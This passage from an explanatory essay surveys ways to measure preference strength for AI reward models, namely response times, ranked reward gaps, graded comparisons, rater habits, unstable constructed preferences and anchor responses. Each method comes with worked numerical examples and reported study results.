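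These results require many choices between the same two options. *A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data* (Echenique, Fallah and Jordan, 2025) avoids this requirement by calculating preferences from features of the options, as a score head does. It mainly uses the drift-diffusion model, in which evidence accumulates at a rate that depends on the difference in quality until it reaches a boundary for one option. Without response times, the model reduces to the logistic curve.

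Response times are most useful when choices are nearly unanimous. In the simplest drift-diffusion model, people take about 48% longer on average to choose between a pair with 99% agreement than a pair with 99.9% agreement. Telling the two pairs apart from choices alone would take hundreds of labels.

Echenique and colleagues tested the method on people choosing between sums of money at different dates. For each person, they fitted the model to 100 choices and predicted 40 others, with an average error rate of 6%. Predictions were better with response times than without. When annotators choose between AI responses, however, they may spend most of the time reading. They may also notice a spelling error at once but need a minute to find a medical error, which would make the spelling correction look like the larger improvement.

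### Ranking comparisons by strength

*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim et al., 2025) uses only the order of response times or other signals of preference strength. It groups comparisons that should be similar in other respects, such as those from the same annotator, and ranks each group from the strongest preference to the weakest. It then trains the reward model to give larger reward gaps to the comparisons ranked as stronger.

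Ranking the gaps between responses gives more information than ranking the responses alone. If A is better than B, B is better than C, and the gap from A to B is larger than the gap from B to C, then B lies closer to C than to A on the scale. With enough responses, and under reasonable assumptions, such rankings determine the scale up to an affine transformation, a result that Kaufmann and colleagues credit to a 1955 paper by Suppes and Winet. In principle, the spacing then doesn't depend on how choice probabilities rise with quality.

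In the training formula, the probability that a comparison with gap *s* comes next in the ranking is e<sup>*s*</sup>, divided by the sum of the same quantity over all comparisons still to be ranked. A dummy entry with a gap of 0 always comes last, which pushes the other gaps above zero. With one comparison in the group, the formula reduces to Bradley-Terry. With two, if the annotator made the first choice faster, gaps of 2 and 1 give this ranking a probability of 0.49, while gaps of 1 and 2 give it 0.22. Bradley-Terry gives both sets of gaps the same likelihood.

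In simulations with artificial response times, the method matched Bradley-Terry with 61% to 83% of the data. The main test on human judgments used MultiPref, where four people judged each pair. Using agreement among the four as the strength signal raised accuracy on the RewardBench 2 benchmark by 3 percentage points over Bradley-Terry. Using annotators' own statements that a preference was slight or clear raised it by only 0.6 points, which was not statistically significant. Real response times worked poorly as a strength signal, possibly because annotators also had to rate several qualities and justify their answers.

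Agreement is the easiest of these signals to use with binary labels because a developer can calculate it from choices alone. But it measures how consistently people choose, so it can't distinguish the spelling correction from the medical one. The Bradley-Terry baseline didn't use agreement, so the test doesn't show whether ranking comparisons works better than fitting Bradley-Terry to the share of people who chose each response. RewardBench 2 also checks only the order of responses.

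### What grades add

Graded comparisons can reveal differences in noise that don't show up in binary choices. Suppose one poem is better than another by 2, and the noise in the perceived difference has a standard deviation of 2. One factual answer is better than another by 1, and the noise has a standard deviation of 1. People choose the better response 84% of the time in both pairs. If they can also answer "much better" when they perceive a difference greater than 2, they will do so for 50% of judgments of the poems and 16% of the factual answers. As with verdicts on single responses, the second cutoff replaces the noise as the unit of the scale. This only works if "much better" stands for the same perceived difference in poems as in factual answers.

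Developers often set the spacing between grades by hand. One method treats four grades of preference as probabilities of 0.95, 0.85, 0.75 and 0.65 that the preferred response is better. Under Bradley-Terry, this fixes the reward gaps at 2.9, 1.7, 1.1 and 0.6.

In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) instead learned the cutoffs between grades from the data. They used two datasets in which people compared responses on a seven-level scale, from significantly worse to significantly better. In 7 of 12 comparisons of average benchmark scores, their best version beat all three hand-set methods they tested. On a test set, it predicted the exact grade 30% of the time and came within one grade 73% of the time. This suggests that grades contain some usable information about strength of preference.

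Learned cutoffs don't guarantee a stable unit. Afsharrad and colleagues prove that if the rewards fit every grade, multiplying all rewards and cutoffs by a number above 1 always improves the fit. They stop this growth with a penalty on the cutoffs, so the penalty helps set the unit, as a penalty does for separable binary labels. Dividing every reward by one of the cutoffs would remove this effect. The model also assumes the same noise for every pair, so it wouldn't detect the difference between the poems and the factual answers.

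A model trained on grades made 35% fewer errors on RewardBench than a plain Bradley-Terry model, and its errors were 87% smaller on average. Its errors never exceeded 2.5, while the Bradley-Terry errors were as large as 20. The difference in size is hard to interpret, because the penalty on cutoffs may have shrunk the whole scale.

Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, give grades a numerical meaning. They suggest telling annotators that "slightly better" means 75% of people would prefer the response. Their analysis assumes that the average grade equals the true share of people who prefer the response. If that share is 80%, for example, 60% of annotators might call the response better (1) and 40% equal (0.5), which averages 0.8.

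Under this assumption, finer grades reduce overfitting, but with unlimited data they lead to the same rewards as binary labels. People also probably can't report what share of others would agree with them.

Finer labels can also make it easier to learn from raters' habits. Kagrecha, Marklund and colleagues (2025), in *Granular feedback merits sophisticated aggregation*, asked 39 crowdworkers in Thailand 1,020 questions about social attitudes. They then used answers from people in one half of the group to predict how the other half answered. With five-point answers, a neural network that could learn each rater's habits needed 44% fewer raters than a simple average to be equally accurate. With binary answers, it needed 17 raters where the average needed 18. When accuracy was measured with losses like those used for reward models, the network needed 29% fewer raters than the average with five-point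 answers.

This may be partly because every rater answered every question, which makes differences in raters' strictness matter less for binary labels. The binary answers also came from collapsing an 11-point scale and assigning neutral answers at random, so answers to actual yes/no questions might be less noisy.

### When grades make a ranking worse

*When Less Is More* (Xu, Zhang and Wang, 2025) proves that a ranking can be more accurate if it ignores how strongly people prefer one item to another and uses only which item they chose. The ranking adds up the results of many comparisons. In the paper's model, a larger gap in quality makes people more likely to choose the better item, but doesn't affect how strong a preference they report.

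Suppose 60% of people choose the better response, and everyone reports a strength of 1 or 3 at random. A binary score of +1 or −1 has a mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.98. Multiplying that score by the reported strength gives a graded score with a mean of 0.4 and a standard deviation of 2.2. The mean doubles but the standard deviation more than doubles, so the graded score needs about 26% more comparisons to be equally reliable.

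The result depends on grades being unrelated to the gap. Suppose instead that people who choose the better response report a strength of 3 75% of the time, and people who choose the worse one report a 3 only 25% of the time. The graded score then has a mean of 0.9 and a standard deviation of 2.1, and it needs less than a quarter as many comparisons as the binary score. Thurstone's model with fixed cutoffs also implies that strong preferences for the better response become more common as the gap grows.

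Xu and colleagues found support in human film ratings. They turned each person's ratings into comparisons between films and used 70% of these to predict which film would win in the rest. Counting wins predicted better than adding up rating differences. However, the test scored only which film won, and counting wins is the natural way to predict that. Adding up differences estimates which film has the higher average rating, which may not be the film that most people prefer.

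Developers need to be careful about adding grades together, but they can still discard the grades or fit a model that learns how informative they are. They can't recover grades later if they collect only choices.

### When people make up their preferences on the spot

All these methods assume that annotators have a stable preference whose strength can be measured. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that people often construct a preference when asked, using whatever considerations come to mind. One annotator gave an AI's neutral answer to "Is Kanye a good role model?" a score of 87 on one occasion and 54 on another. The answer could seem balanced or evasive, and the annotator may have noticed a different quality each time.

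How people are asked can also change which option they prefer. Ghafouri and colleagues cite classic experiments in which people chose one option but assigned a higher number to the other. If choices and payments disagree like this, combining them won't recover one underlying scale, because they measure different things.

Ghafouri and colleagues examined 44 cases in PRISM in which someone gave an identical exchange scores at least 15 points apart. They classified 57% as answers without a real preference and 32% as constructed preferences. In one case, a person rated the same greeting 10, 50 and 100. Because they selected these cases for inconsistency, the percentages don't describe annotation in general. In another dataset, 71% of ratings of equivalent prompts were within 15 points of each other.

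Binary labels would hide some of this instability. With a cutoff of 50, scores of 87 and 54 both become yes, but scores of 10 and 100 still give opposite labels. Asking for finer judgments won't reveal a more precise preference if there isn't one. Before paying for detailed labels, a developer can ask the same person to judge a few items twice and check whether the payments or grades are similar.

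### Anchor responses

A cheaper way to keep the zero fixed is to have every rater label the same few anchor responses, mixed in with the rest. Suppose 400 people judge one anchor each month, and its pass rate falls from 60% to 40%. The response hasn't changed, so the raters have become stricter, by about 0.5 units of noise, with a standard error of about 0.09. If a response from the old policy passed 50% of the time last month, and one from the new policy passes 50% of the time this month, the new response is better by about 0.5 units.

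A second anchor can show whether the unit has changed. Suppose careful raters pass two anchors 31% and 69% of the time, which puts the anchors one unit of noise apart. Less consistent raters pass them 40% and 60% of the time, which puts the anchors about half a unit apart. The second group's noise is about twice as large, so doubling their fitted distances puts both groups on the same scale. This assumes that noise is equal across responses within each group.

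Anchors work only if raters treat them like other responses. Raters who recognise an anchor may repeat their earlier answer, which would hide a change in their standards. Strictness can also vary by topic, so anchors about history may not show how strictly raters judge medical advice.

When the labels are choices between answers, an anchor answer for each prompt sets that prompt's zero but doesn't link its unit to those of other prompts. An anchor improvement, which is assigned a value of 1, can link the units. In *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, some annotators valued improvements relative to an anchor improvement, and others valued them in dollars. The dataset combines both kinds of valuation, so its results don't show which works better.

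Annotators could also answer a binary question about improvements, such as whether correcting a medical error matters more than a reference improvement. With reference improvements of several sizes, these answers would rank the gaps between responses across prompts, which can fix both the spacing and a common unit. They could distinguish the medical correction from the spelling correction even if 99% of people chose the better response in both pairs. Each judgment is more demanding, though, because it involves four responses instead of two.
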